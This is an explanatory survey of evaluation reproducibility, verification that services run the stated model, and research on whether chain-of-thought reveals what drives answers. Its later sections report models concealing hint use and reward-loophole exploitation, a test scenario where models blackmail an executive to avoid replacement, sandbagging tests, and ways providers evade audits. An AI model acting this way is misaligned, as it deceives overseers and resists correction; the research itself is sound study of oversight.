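Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run, but FP32 doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their LayerCast method stores the weights in BF16 and calculates in FP32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, the Qwen reasoning model scored 43.33% on AIME'24 in all six configurations tested, just as it did in FP32. The paper doesn't report LayerCast's running time, but it is probably not much faster than full FP32 because the arithmetic is still in FP32.

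### How many runs an average needs

For anyone with enough computing power, the same researchers recommend sampling several runs at a temperature above 0 and reporting the mean with error bars. How many runs this takes depends on the number of questions. If a model solves each of N questions with probability p, the standard deviation of its mean score over k runs is:

SD = √( p(1 − p) / (N k) )

If a model has a 0.7 probability of answering each of 30 questions correctly, its score on a single run has a standard deviation of √(0.21/30), or about 8.4 percentage points. The standard deviation falls to 2.1 points for the mean of 16 runs and 1.0 for the mean of 64, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

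Comparing two models requires more runs, because both means are uncertain. With 16 runs each, the difference between the means has a standard deviation of √2 × 2.1, or about 3.0 points, so a gap of less than about six points could easily be due to chance.

The calculation assumes that every question has the same probability of success and that answers are independent. Real questions differ in difficulty, which reduces the spread. If the model always solves half of the questions and solves the other half 40% of the time, its average is still 70%, but the standard deviation of one run falls to 6.3 points. A shared fault, such as a broken grader that marks down many answers in the same run, increases the spread. The calculation also treats the 30 questions as fixed. More runs give a better estimate of the score on those questions, but they don't show how the model would do on 30 others.

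Yuan and colleagues computed the Qwen reasoning model's mean score on AIME'24 in six configurations. With 16 sampled runs per configuration, the standard deviation of the means was between 0.8 and 1.7 points, depending on the number format. With 64 runs, it was between 0.4 and 0.7. For the model's average score of about 54%, the formula gives 2.3 points with 16 runs and 1.1 with 64. The measured values are somewhat lower, as one would expect when questions differ in difficulty.

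At 64 runs, scores varied more in FP32 than in BF16 (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.37 points), which seems to contradict the greedy results. Each standard deviation was estimated from six values, so it is uncertain by about a third. The researchers also attribute the reversal to the small dataset and to sampling.

For p = 0.5 and 30 questions, the formula gives 9.1 points for one run, almost the same as the 9.15 points measured for the Qwen reasoning model over 12 greedy configurations. Changing the hardware and batch size therefore moved the score about as much as drawing a new random sample would have.

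### Flips behind a stable average

A stable average can hide many changed answers, as Verma's caching test showed. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*, studied this effect in diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in many tokens in parallel over repeated steps. They varied settings such as the batch size, the number format and the number of random samples behind each answer. For each question, they defined a flip rate over a set of configurations C:

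flip rate = 1 − (number of configurations that give the most common answer) / |C|

Fang and colleagues found that predictions flipped on several benchmarks while accuracy stayed largely unchanged. One of their questions asks what is likely in regions where the prevailing wind blows from the ocean to the shore. The correct answer is heavier rainfall, but the model chose frequent hurricanes in an 8-bit format and cold temperatures in both BF16 and FP16. Two of the three formats gave the same answer, so the flip rate is 1 − 2/3, or one third. Accuracy is the same in all three formats because every answer is wrong. The flip rate therefore catches changes that the flip share F misses.

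Their tables give weaker support for the same conclusion. The "sample-level" standard deviations they report measure the spread between questions within a configuration, which is large whenever a model gets some questions right and others wrong. This is why they are roughly 0.3 to 0.5, hundreds of times larger than some of the standard deviations for whole datasets. For Llama 2 on a test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy was 0.7824 at every temperature, and the reported sample-level figure was 0.4127. A model with the same accuracy whose answers never changed would give √(0.7824 × 0.2176), or about 0.413. The flip rate is therefore a better measure for an auditor who wants to know how much answers vary between runs.

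### What token probabilities add

Comparing texts shows a numerical difference only after it has changed a token. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, compared the probabilities themselves. They ran each test prompt 50 times alongside other prompts, on four open models and four types of GPU, and stopped the comparison where the texts first diverged. For each candidate token they computed the standard deviation of its probability over the runs, and the range:

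R = (highest probability in any run) − (lowest probability in any run)

The range was below 0.01% for about 90% of the candidate tokens and reached 5% for roughly 1% of them. Almost all of the larger variations occurred at probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

The softmax function explains this pattern. With only two candidate tokens, the probability p of the first depends on the difference d between their logits, and its sensitivity to that difference is:

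dp/dd = p(1 − p)

The rate at which a probability p changes with the logit difference is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Increasing the logit difference by 0.1 therefore moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.525, but one of 0.99 only to 0.991. The logits varied by similar amounts at all probabilities.

The four models and four GPU types also showed similar variation, as did versions of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that models differ in stability mainly because some have more close choices or write longer answers. They suggest that recording the probabilities in a single run might be enough to estimate how sensitive an answer is to rounding. They did not test this, but an auditor could at least use the probabilities to find where a rerun is most likely to diverge.

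Fu's team found more variation with larger batches, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. The results appear to conflict, but the studies made different comparisons. Fu's team compared repeated runs on a single GPU, while Yuan's team compared different types and numbers of GPUs at each batch size. Neither result is safe to use as a general rule about batch size.

### Agents

Repeated runs of an agent have more sources of variation because tools can return different results and some tests use a simulated user or a model as judge. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each of six agent configurations on SWE-Bench-Verified, a test of software repair. The same configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. A reported improvement from 31% to 33% on a single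 run could therefore be due to chance.

*CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a group of agents that rank possible diagnoses of rare diseases. The researchers removed agents that act after the ranking is complete and so cannot affect it. Scores on 624 patients still changed by up to 2.4 points, because each test called the ranking model again at temperature 0.3. In one comparison, the result changed for 57 patients. A reader who didn't know how the system works could have concluded that one of the removed agents had been making the rankings worse.

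The judge can contribute as much variation as the agent. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), complete reruns with a fresh environment and simulated user gave standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. When the judge scored fixed trajectories three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79. Three runs give only rough estimates. Still, an auditor can easily grade stored trajectories again before attributing a changed score to the agent.

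Scores for whole benchmarks again hide what happens on individual tasks. Two measures make this visible. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If an agent has succeeded in c of n runs on a task, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of 34%.

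*ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on 107 planning and optimisation tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of GLM-5.1 on 32 coding test points, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-6 Astra on 50 computer-use tasks.

| Study | Model | Runs | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ORAgentBench* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 44% | 13% |
| *AgentLens* | GLM-5.1 | 5 | 97% | 47% |
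| *cua-speedrun* | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 88% | 84% |

The overall quality score in *AgentLens* had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, although half of the test points (16 of 32) gave mixed results. That is too many to fit the paper's description of the variation as concentrated in a small set of unstable points.

Astra's results show that an agent can be highly repeatable, at least on tasks it usually solves. Stronger models may be more repeatable. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, at finding the causes of faults in software systems. Over three runs, the share of cases with mixed results was 32–36% for Luna and 7–8% for Sol, while the share solved at least once was only 2–7 points higher for Sol. With Luna, one agent scored 62%, 69% and 76% on its three runs and another scored between 66% and 71%, so comparing single runs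 could have favoured either agent.

A Princeton tracker shows that AI agents became only slightly more reliable over 24 months, while their accuracy rose steadily. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that the gap between being able to solve a task once and being able to solve it repeatedly widens as tasks get longer.

An agent can also fail consistently. For tasks at a simulated airline service desk, Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists one agent with 32.1% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.69, and another with 80.8% accuracy but an outcome consistency of 0.65.

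Early decisions explain some of the largest differences between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-claim task and 0.10 on another. The paper attributes such swings to early branching, after which the runs face different situations. Comparing, say, the seventh action of each run is then not very informative. To avoid this problem, *GraphACM* (2026) proposes merging equivalent states from different runs into the nodes of a graph and drawing each action as an edge. The graph shows where runs in the same situation acted differently.

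*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) defines one level of consistency for the sequence of tools an agent uses and another for the arguments passed to them, and hypothesises that the sequence varies much less between runs than the arguments do. Two runs that both search a database and then send an email would agree at the first level even if they emailed different people, so the second level may matter more to an auditor.

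### Does deterministic inference hide what an auditor should see?

*Stochastic CHAOS* argues that forcing a model to give one output per prompt hides the range of its behaviour. With independent samples, the chance of seeing a behaviour of probability q at least once in n runs is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A harmful answer that appears 1% of the time has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples and a 95% chance in 300. If the greedy output is harmless, a deterministic greedy test will never show the harmful answer to that prompt.

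In FP32 tests by Yuan and colleagues, the Qwen reasoning model solved exactly 13 of the 30 AIME'24 problems (43%) in every greedy configuration. Its mean score over 64 sampled runs was between 53% and 56%. The greedy score was repeatable, but it underestimated by at least ten points how well the model performs when users sample from it.

The experiment in *Stochastic CHAOS* is less convincing. It tested 17 models on four older language-understanding tasks and on reworded versions of the same questions, and measured robustness as accuracy on the reworded versions divided by accuracy on the originals. Claude scored 0.79–0.82 with greedy decoding and 0.85–0.91 with sampling. But greedy decoding used one answer, while sampling used a majority vote over ten, so the vote may account for some or all of the advantage.

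The argument also conflates greedy decoding with deterministic computation. vLLM and SGLang offer seeded sampling, which lets an engine draw 300 different samples and reproduce any of them exactly. The paper accepts deterministic modes for debugging, on-policy reinforcement learning and regression testing, which checks whether an update has changed a system's behaviour. But it objects to making these modes the norm for evaluation and deployment.

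An auditor can use repeated sampling to estimate how often a model behaves in a certain way, and exact replay to study individual runs. If three of 300 samples contain a harmful answer, the estimated rate is 1%. The auditor can then replay those three runs and change one condition at a time, if someone stored the seeds, the configuration and, for an agent, every tool result.

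## Testing whether an output came from the stated model

An auditor learns little from replaying a run if a different model produced the original, and companies don't always serve the model they advertise. A provider may substitute a smaller model or quantise the weights (store them with fewer bits) to save money, or it may make a mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' tool calls were only 61–72% similar to those of a reference version. It also cites a bug at Anthropic that stopped the software from choosing the most probable tokens and went unnoticed for weeks.

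An auditor can sample answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, and compare the two sets statistically. This needs only text from the service. An auditor who has the weights can also run the model over a recorded answer and check that it would have produced those tokens.

### Comparing samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to both sources with the same settings. They then test the null hypothesis that the reference distribution P and the service's distribution Q are identical. Their test statistic estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

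MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, z and z′ are two answers from the service, E is the average, and k measures how similar two answers are. The k that worked best counts the positions where two answers have the same token. If the service runs the reference model, answers resemble each other as much across the two sets as within each set, and the MMD is zero apart from sampling error.

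Suppose a prompt asks for heads or tails, and the reference model answers "heads" 80% of the time but the service does so only 50% of the time. Two answers from the reference model agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two answers from the service agree with probability 0.50, and an answer from the reference model agrees with one from the service with the same probability. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18.

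To judge whether the service's statistic could be due to chance, the auditor repeatedly draws two sets of answers from the reference model alone and computes the same statistic for each pair. At a 5% significance level, the service fails the test if its statistic is higher than 95% of these values.

Gao and colleagues tested whether outputs came from the stated model, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, up to 50 tokens long. They measured power, the probability of detecting a real difference. Across five open models, median power was 77.4% against quantised versions and versions with a watermark, a statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. Power was much lower for telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. A different model was easier to detect, with 100% power except within the Llama family, where power was 75% for Llama 3.1 8B against the 70B version.

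In summer 2024, the same researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve a model, for four Llama models. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights at both full and 16-bit precision. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test doesn't identify the cause, which could be quantisation or a wrongly implemented setting. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

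Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, cut the cost by asking for very short answers. They audit relays, which pass users' requests on to models that other companies run. Each of their five prompts asks for a choice from a fixed set, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models that pick a "random" number favour some numbers over others, and these preferences differ between models. The auditor asks each question 50 times and compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted endpoint, using a chi-squared test:

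χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

The expected counts assume that both sources have the same distribution. Each question gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if that assumption holds. The Cauchy combination test merges the five p-values into one:

T = (1/5) Σⱼ tan(π(½ − pⱼ))

p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

One question with a very low p-value is enough to make the combined value low. If four questions have p-values of 0.5 and the fifth has 0.0005, the combined value is about 0.0025, whereas a plain average would be 0.40.

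Miao and colleagues tested 240 substitutions among 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. In a closer analysis of four claimed models, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct with 250 requests, and each audit cost $0.003–0.048. False alarms have little effect on that percentage, because it averages over 15 substitutes and only one honest service for each claimed model. A test that rejected every service would score 93.8%. The researchers turned written reasoning off or down to the lowest setting, so a provider that used a cheaper model only for long reasoning could pass.

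### Evading a comparison, or failing it honestly

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists random substitution among the ways a provider could hide what it is doing. If the service sends a fraction r of requests to a substitute with distribution S, its overall distribution is (1 − r)P + rS, and the MMD becomes:

MMD(P, Q) = r² MMD(P, S)

If 10% of requests go to a substitute model, the statistic is 1% of its value under full substitution, so the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many samples.

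A provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the real model. Five odd questions, each repeated 50 times, would be easy to recognise. Gao and colleagues' test works with any prompts, so an auditor can choose ones that look like ordinary traffic.

Honest services can also fail such tests. Miao and colleagues found that some unchanged models were rejected after their configuration changed. A relay that adds its own system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's text) can therefore look like one that has switched models.

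*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to three unofficial resellers. At one, answers sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official models' answers on mathematics and science tests. The paper also warns that a pass does not guarantee that a reseller is serving the stated model, because the test covers only the samples it evaluates.

Sampling a service in June gives an auditor no direct evidence about an answer the service logged in March. To check that answer, the auditor has to recompute it.

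### Recomputing a recorded answer

Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because a verifier who already has the text can feed it all in at once and get the logits for every position. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that checking is three to five times faster.

The simplest check uses cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the stated model assigns to the recorded tokens. Text from a quantised model tends to have slightly higher cross-entropy. But a provider can hide this by lowering the temperature, which makes the text more probable. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, detection based on cross-entropy fell almost to chance.

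Their own method, Token-DiFR, resists the trick by using the random seed. With seeded sampling, a verifier who knows the seed can regenerate the noise that the engine added to the logits and predict which token had the highest total:

1. Run the stated model over the prompt and the recorded answer to get the logits ℓᵢ at each position.
2. Regenerate the noise gᵢ from the seed and compute zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ, where T is the temperature.
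3. Subtract the recorded token's total from the highest total. The result is the token's score, which is zero if the two tokens are the same.
4. Cap extreme scores and average over a batch of tokens.
5. Compare the average with a threshold, based on the scores of answers that trusted machines generated with the correct settings.

In the earlier example, "The dog chased", the logits were 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". If the temperature is 1 and the seed gives noise of 0.3, 1.2 and −0.5, the totals are 2.3, 2.2 and −0.4, so the verifier expects "cat". If the log has "ball" instead, the score is 0.1, which rounding might explain, but "car" would score 2.7, which is much harder to explain by rounding.

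Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models and report the results as AUC, the probability that a batch from a faulty configuration scores higher than one from a correct configuration. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three, where "8-bit cache" means that the engine stores its keys and values with fewer bits:

| Tokens per batch | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Wrong seed | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
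|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 1.000 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 1.000 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 1.000 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

AUC covers every threshold, including those with many false alarms. The AUC for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens drops from 0.999 to 0.977 when it includes only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%. The small temperature change is hard to detect because 99% of the tokens still match the verifier's. Cross-entropy did detect it, so the researchers recommend running several scores side by side.

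The provider does no extra work, and the verifier pays for one pass over each answer. At a few dollars per million tokens, checking 10,000 tokens costs a few cents. A batch that large usually combines many answers, so the verdict applies to the whole batch, not to any single answer. A long chain of thought might contain enough tokens to check on its own, but the tests used at most 512 tokens per answer.

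Sampling at temperature 0 involves no randomness, so anyone with the weights can check a public service. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's were close to the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three diverged more, but two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass this test by serving the real model only at temperature 0, so checking ordinary traffic requires a provider that lets users set the seed and discloses how it samples.

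### Less noise, tighter threshold

Even an honest provider gets scores above zero, because its logits differ slightly from the verifier's. The threshold has to allow for this noise. Suppose the scores of single tokens have a standard deviation of σ and a fault raises their mean by δ. If the scores are independent and equally spread with and without the fault, an auditor who accepts 1% false alarms and 1% misses needs about this many tokens:

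n ≈ (4.65 σ / δ)²

Halving the noise, σ, cuts the number of tokens needed to a quarter. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, σ was 0.25 when an honest provider used an A100 GPU and the verifier used an H200. It was 0.06 when both used H200s but the provider split the model across four. To detect a rise of 0.02, the formula gives about 3,400 tokens in the first case and 200 in the second.

Too much noise can make an honest provider look worse than a faulty one. In the measurements below, the verifier always used a single H200 with vLLM:

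| Provider's configuration | Acceptable? | Tokens matching the verifier's | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the verifier's | Yes | 100% (rounded) | 0.00 |
| Four H200s | Yes | 98% | 0.00 |
| A100 | Yes | 97% | 0.02 |
| Hugging Face software instead of vLLM | Disputable | 95% | 0.06 |
| 8-bit cache | No | 96% | 0.02 |
| 4-bit weights | No | 93% | 0.05 |
| Wrong seed | No | 85% | 0.27 |

A verifier who accepts the Hugging Face version can't use the mean score to reject 4-bit weights. Karvonen and colleagues left that version out of their main results because its behaviour differed as much as a quantised cache's did. Leaving it out is reasonable, but the error rates depend on that choice.

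The verifier doesn't need a threshold when there is no noise. If both sides use batch-invariant kernels on the same hardware and software, a single differing bit shows a deviation. *EigenAI* (2026) relies on this to settle disputes about an answer by rerunning the computation and checking that the results are identical. Cankaya points out that unexplained noise gives a dishonest operator plausible deniability. Once the verifier knows the conditions of the original run, the same rounding differences become a fingerprint of the operator's hardware and software.

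### Fingerprints of internal values

Each token is weak evidence, because even the model with 4-bit weights chose the expected token 93% of the time. A verifier needs fewer tokens if the provider also saves some of the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes before the logits.

Every 32 tokens, *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves the 128 largest values in the final layer, because rounding affects large values least. It encodes these values as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes the values and counts how many have a different exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale. An answer fails if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits differ too much.

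Unaltered runs on different GPUs and attention kernels had at most 28 mismatches. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67, and using a different model caused at least 125. Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no misses, but they chose the thresholds after analysing some of the same measurements, so this result doesn't show how well the method would work on new models or hardware. They also say the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation is small.

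Activation-DiFR, the second method of Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the activations by projecting them onto a few random directions. It detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. Noise affects this method too. Detecting an 8-bit cache in Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.999 required the provider to save 0.28 bytes per token when both sides used H200s, but 7.25 bytes when the provider used an A100. TOPLOC needed 0.56 and 32 bytes per token in the same two setups.

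Activation fingerprints show that the stated model processed a text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could write a chain of thought by hand or with a cheaper model, run the stated model over it and save a valid fingerprint. This is much harder to do under Token-DiFR, because each recorded token has to be the one that the stated model's logits and the seed select.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using TOPLOC in a reinforcement learning run where untrusted machines generated the model's attempts. Validators could check the TOPLOC fingerprints up to 100 times faster than the machines produced the text, and they had separate checks for the sampling. The validators didn't have to check every batch, because the machines couldn't predict which ones would be checked. If a machine falsifies 50 batches and validators check 5% at random, they catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰,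 or about 92%.

All these recomputation methods require the model's weights, so an outside user can't apply them to a closed model. The developer would have to run the check or give an auditor access. Karvonen and colleagues also didn't test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject.

### Proofs about training

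A developer could serve the weights it names and still misdescribe how it trained them. In proof-of-learning, the developer keeps checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier repeats selected stretches of training to see whether they lead to the next checkpoint. Training-data verification aims to show that the developer used only the declared data to produce the weights. A zero-knowledge proof aims to convince a verifier that a computation was correct while keeping the weights and the data secret.

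Repeating part of a training run raises the same problem of noise. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides training into blocks that a verifier can recompute. Longer blocks let the developer keep fewer records, but more rounding differences accumulate within each block, so the verifier has to tolerate a larger error.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this tolerance, but they are very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 986 seconds to commit to the computation for one forward pass of Llama 2 13B and 803 seconds to prove it. At that rate, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 41 days if every token needed its own pass.

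*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reduces the computation needed for proofs about training by proving only a single forward evaluation, so the amount doesn't grow with the number of training steps. It handles models with about 100 times as many parameters as the largest earlier system in its comparison, and takes less time than earlier systems needed to prove one training step of a much smaller model. But it certifies only the outcome of training, so it can't replace a record of the training steps. Proving every step of a frontier training run is still far from feasible, even though the most demanding assurance levels proposed for audits require this kind of proof.

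### Authentic outputs can still be wrong

A verifier with the weights could have confirmed as authentic all ten of GPT-5.2's identical, mostly wrong gene lists in Riasat's test.

Recomputation also takes the recorded inputs as given. If a search tool returned false information, the model's response would still pass, because the model wrote it after reading the false result. If a developer deletes a whole session from the log, the verifier has nothing to recompute. A pass also does not show that a chain of thought is faithful.

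## Experiments on whether written reasoning shows what produced the answer

A recorded answer can pass every recomputation test even if the written steps before it did not influence it. To find out whether the steps mattered, researchers change part of the prompt or the reasoning, rerun the model and check whether the answer changes.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular option. For example, the user might remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, or the answer might appear in the question's metadata. The researchers took the cases where a model chose the hinted option only when the hint was present, and checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged relying on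 the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Models sometimes switch answers by chance, so the hint did not cause every switch. Chen and colleagues correct for this with a factor α:

α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) p)

Here n is the number of options, p is the share of questions on which the model switches to the hinted option, and q is the share on which it switches to some other option. Suppose that on 100 questions with four options, the model switches to the hinted option 40 times and to one of the two remaining options 10 times. That is about five switches to each remaining option by chance, so about five of the 40 switches to the hinted option are probably due to chance too, and α is 35/40, or 0.875. If the model mentions the hint in 10 of the 40 cases, the raw rate is 25% and the corrected rate is 0.25/0.875, or about 29%.

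Claude's chains of thought averaged about 2,060 tokens when they left out the hint and 1,440 when they mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a planted loophole that earned the reward without a proper solution. The models learned to exploit it on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six training environments they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their chains of thought.

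A model can pick a hinted letter without writing out any steps. The results therefore provide little evidence about problems that a model can solve only by writing out the steps, where it would be harder to leave out whatever the answer depends on.

### An unmentioned hint can still shape the steps

Zaman and Srivastava (2026) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. For example, a professor's remark might lead the model to look harder for arguments in favour of option A. If those arguments then lead it to choose A, the written steps did produce the answer, even though they never mention the professor.

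Causal mediation analysis can separate the two routes. Let Y(h, c) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model sees prompt h and chain of thought c. The prompt either has the hint (1) or lacks it (0), and c₁ and c₀ are chains of thought that the model wrote with and without the hint. Then:

total effect = Y(1, c₁) − Y(0, c₀)

indirect effect = Y(0, c₁) − Y(0, c₀)

Researchers measure the indirect effect by removing the hint from the prompt but keeping the reasoning that the model wrote with the hint. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint, 70% with it, and 55% when the hint is removed but the reasoning is kept. The total effect is 50 percentage points, and the indirect effect, through the written reasoning, is 35.

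In tests on Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can change the answer through the chain of thought even when the chain of thought doesn't mention it. Many of the chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of them for some models.

This reply defends the view that the written reasoning leads to the answer, but an auditor still can't see what led to the reasoning. Someone who reads a list of arguments for option A will conclude that the model chose A on the merits, when it might have argued for B if the professor had preferred B.

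Zaman and Srivastava also attribute many omissions to tight length limits. Their measure, faithful@k, counts a success if any of k sampled chains mentions the hint, and with larger token budgets the success rate reached 90% in some settings. But a model that mentions the hint in only 25% of its chains would mention it at least once in eight attempts 90% of the time, since 1 − 0.75⁸ is 0.90. An auditor investigating a logged answer has only the one chain that preceded it. Length limits also don't explain the results for Claude, which omitted the hint more often in its longer chains.

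### Resampling from a chosen sentence

Hint experiments test the influence of something in the prompt. Resampling tests a sentence in the reasoning itself:

1. Cut the chain of thought immediately after the sentence and have the model continue to an answer, 100 times.
2. Cut it immediately before the sentence and have the model continue another 100 times, so that it writes something else at that point.
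3. Compare the answers from the two sets.

Suppose 90 of the 100 continuations with the sentence keep the original answer, but only 40 of the 100 without it do. The sentence then raises the chance of that answer by 50 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100) ≈ 0.057

A 95% interval runs from about 39 to 61 points, narrow enough to show that the sentence matters. With ten continuations in each set, the interval would run from about 14 to 86 points, and an auditor could say little about the size of the effect.

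In step 2, the model often writes the removed sentence again in other words, which makes the sentence's effect look smaller than it is. Suppose this happens in 60 of the 100 continuations, and those still give the original answer 90% of the time, while the other 40 give it 40% of the time. The answer then survives in 54 + 16 = 70 cases, so the sentence seems to add only 20 points, although its real effect is 50. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by comparing the sentence only with replacements that differ from it in meaning. It measures the gap between the two sets of answers with the KL divergence, which also works when there are more than two possible answers. In the example the divergence is 0.55, with p for the continuations that have the sentence and q for those that don't.

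In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four bits each and gets 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary, and its first zero doesn't count. Partway through, the model proposes converting the number to decimal and working out the binary length from that, which leads it to the correct answer, 19. Resampling identifies that proposal as a turning point. Across problems, sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to matter more than sentences that carried out a calculation, even though calculations make up much of the text. An auditor who checks only the arithmetic could miss the sentences the answer depended on.

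*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied resampling to models' decisions. In one scenario, an AI agent with access to a company's email learns that it is about to be replaced and has the means to blackmail the executive responsible. Models that chose blackmail often wrote about preserving themselves. When the researchers resampled those sentences, the rate of blackmail changed little. The stated motive therefore probably did not drive the decision, although the transcript alone would suggest that it did.

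The same study found that sentences the researchers wrote and inserted into the reasoning had small and unstable effects compared with sentences the model produced on resampling. This casts some doubt on older faithfulness tests that insert mistakes by hand, since a model may ignore text it would never have written. When an idea kept reappearing after its sentence was removed, the researchers resampled until it no longer appeared anywhere later in the text. Important planning statements were hard to remove this way, but removing them had large effects.

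*Thought Branches* also supports Zaman and Srivastava on hints. A hint that the model never mentioned shifted its reasoning slightly at many points, and the accumulated effect persisted after the researchers removed the hint from the prompt. No single sentence reveals the hint, so even a careful reader of one transcript would probably miss it.

Resampling takes a lot of compute. For a chain of thought with 150 sentences and 4,000 tokens, generating 100 continuations from every sentence takes about 30 million tokens. Testing only the three or four sentences that seem most important would take far fewer. The auditor also needs the full reasoning and an engine that can resume from the middle of it, so for most closed models the developer would have to run the test.

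### From faithfulness to monitorability

Complete faithfulness may be more than an auditor needs. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication. The text omits part of the computation, but a reader who knows that 2 × 2 is 4 can still follow it. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, therefore measure monitorability, which is how accurately a monitor predicts a particular property of the model's behaviour. The result depends on the monitor as well as the model, because a monitor that can't read French can't use reasoning written in French, even if it is faithful.

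To score a monitor, the tester has to know the right answer independently. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier paper on the same project, obtain it in three ways:

| Test type | Example | What the monitor has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A question with and without a hint | That the hint influenced the answer |
| Process | A mathematics problem that the model can solve only with one of a few theorems | That the model used one of them |
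| Outcome-property | A coding task that is impossible, although the model's program passes the tests | That the model subverted the tests |

An intervention test works like Anthropic's hint experiment, except that the researchers sample answers many times with and without the hint instead of comparing two single answers. They tell the monitor in both cases that the model received the hint, which is false for half of the transcripts. A monitor that treats every hint as having had an effect will therefore raise false alarms. In one test, the model takes a cybersecurity exam after reading that it won't be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge, and the monitor has to detect whether the model gave wrong answers on purpose.

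The tests cover harmless behaviour as well as misconduct. The harmless tests are useful because well-behaved models may misbehave too rarely to provide enough cases of misconduct, and Guan and colleagues found some correlation between the scores for the two.

Their metric multiplies the true positive rate (TPR), the share of real cases that the monitor flags, by the true negative rate (TNR), the share of other cases that it leaves alone:

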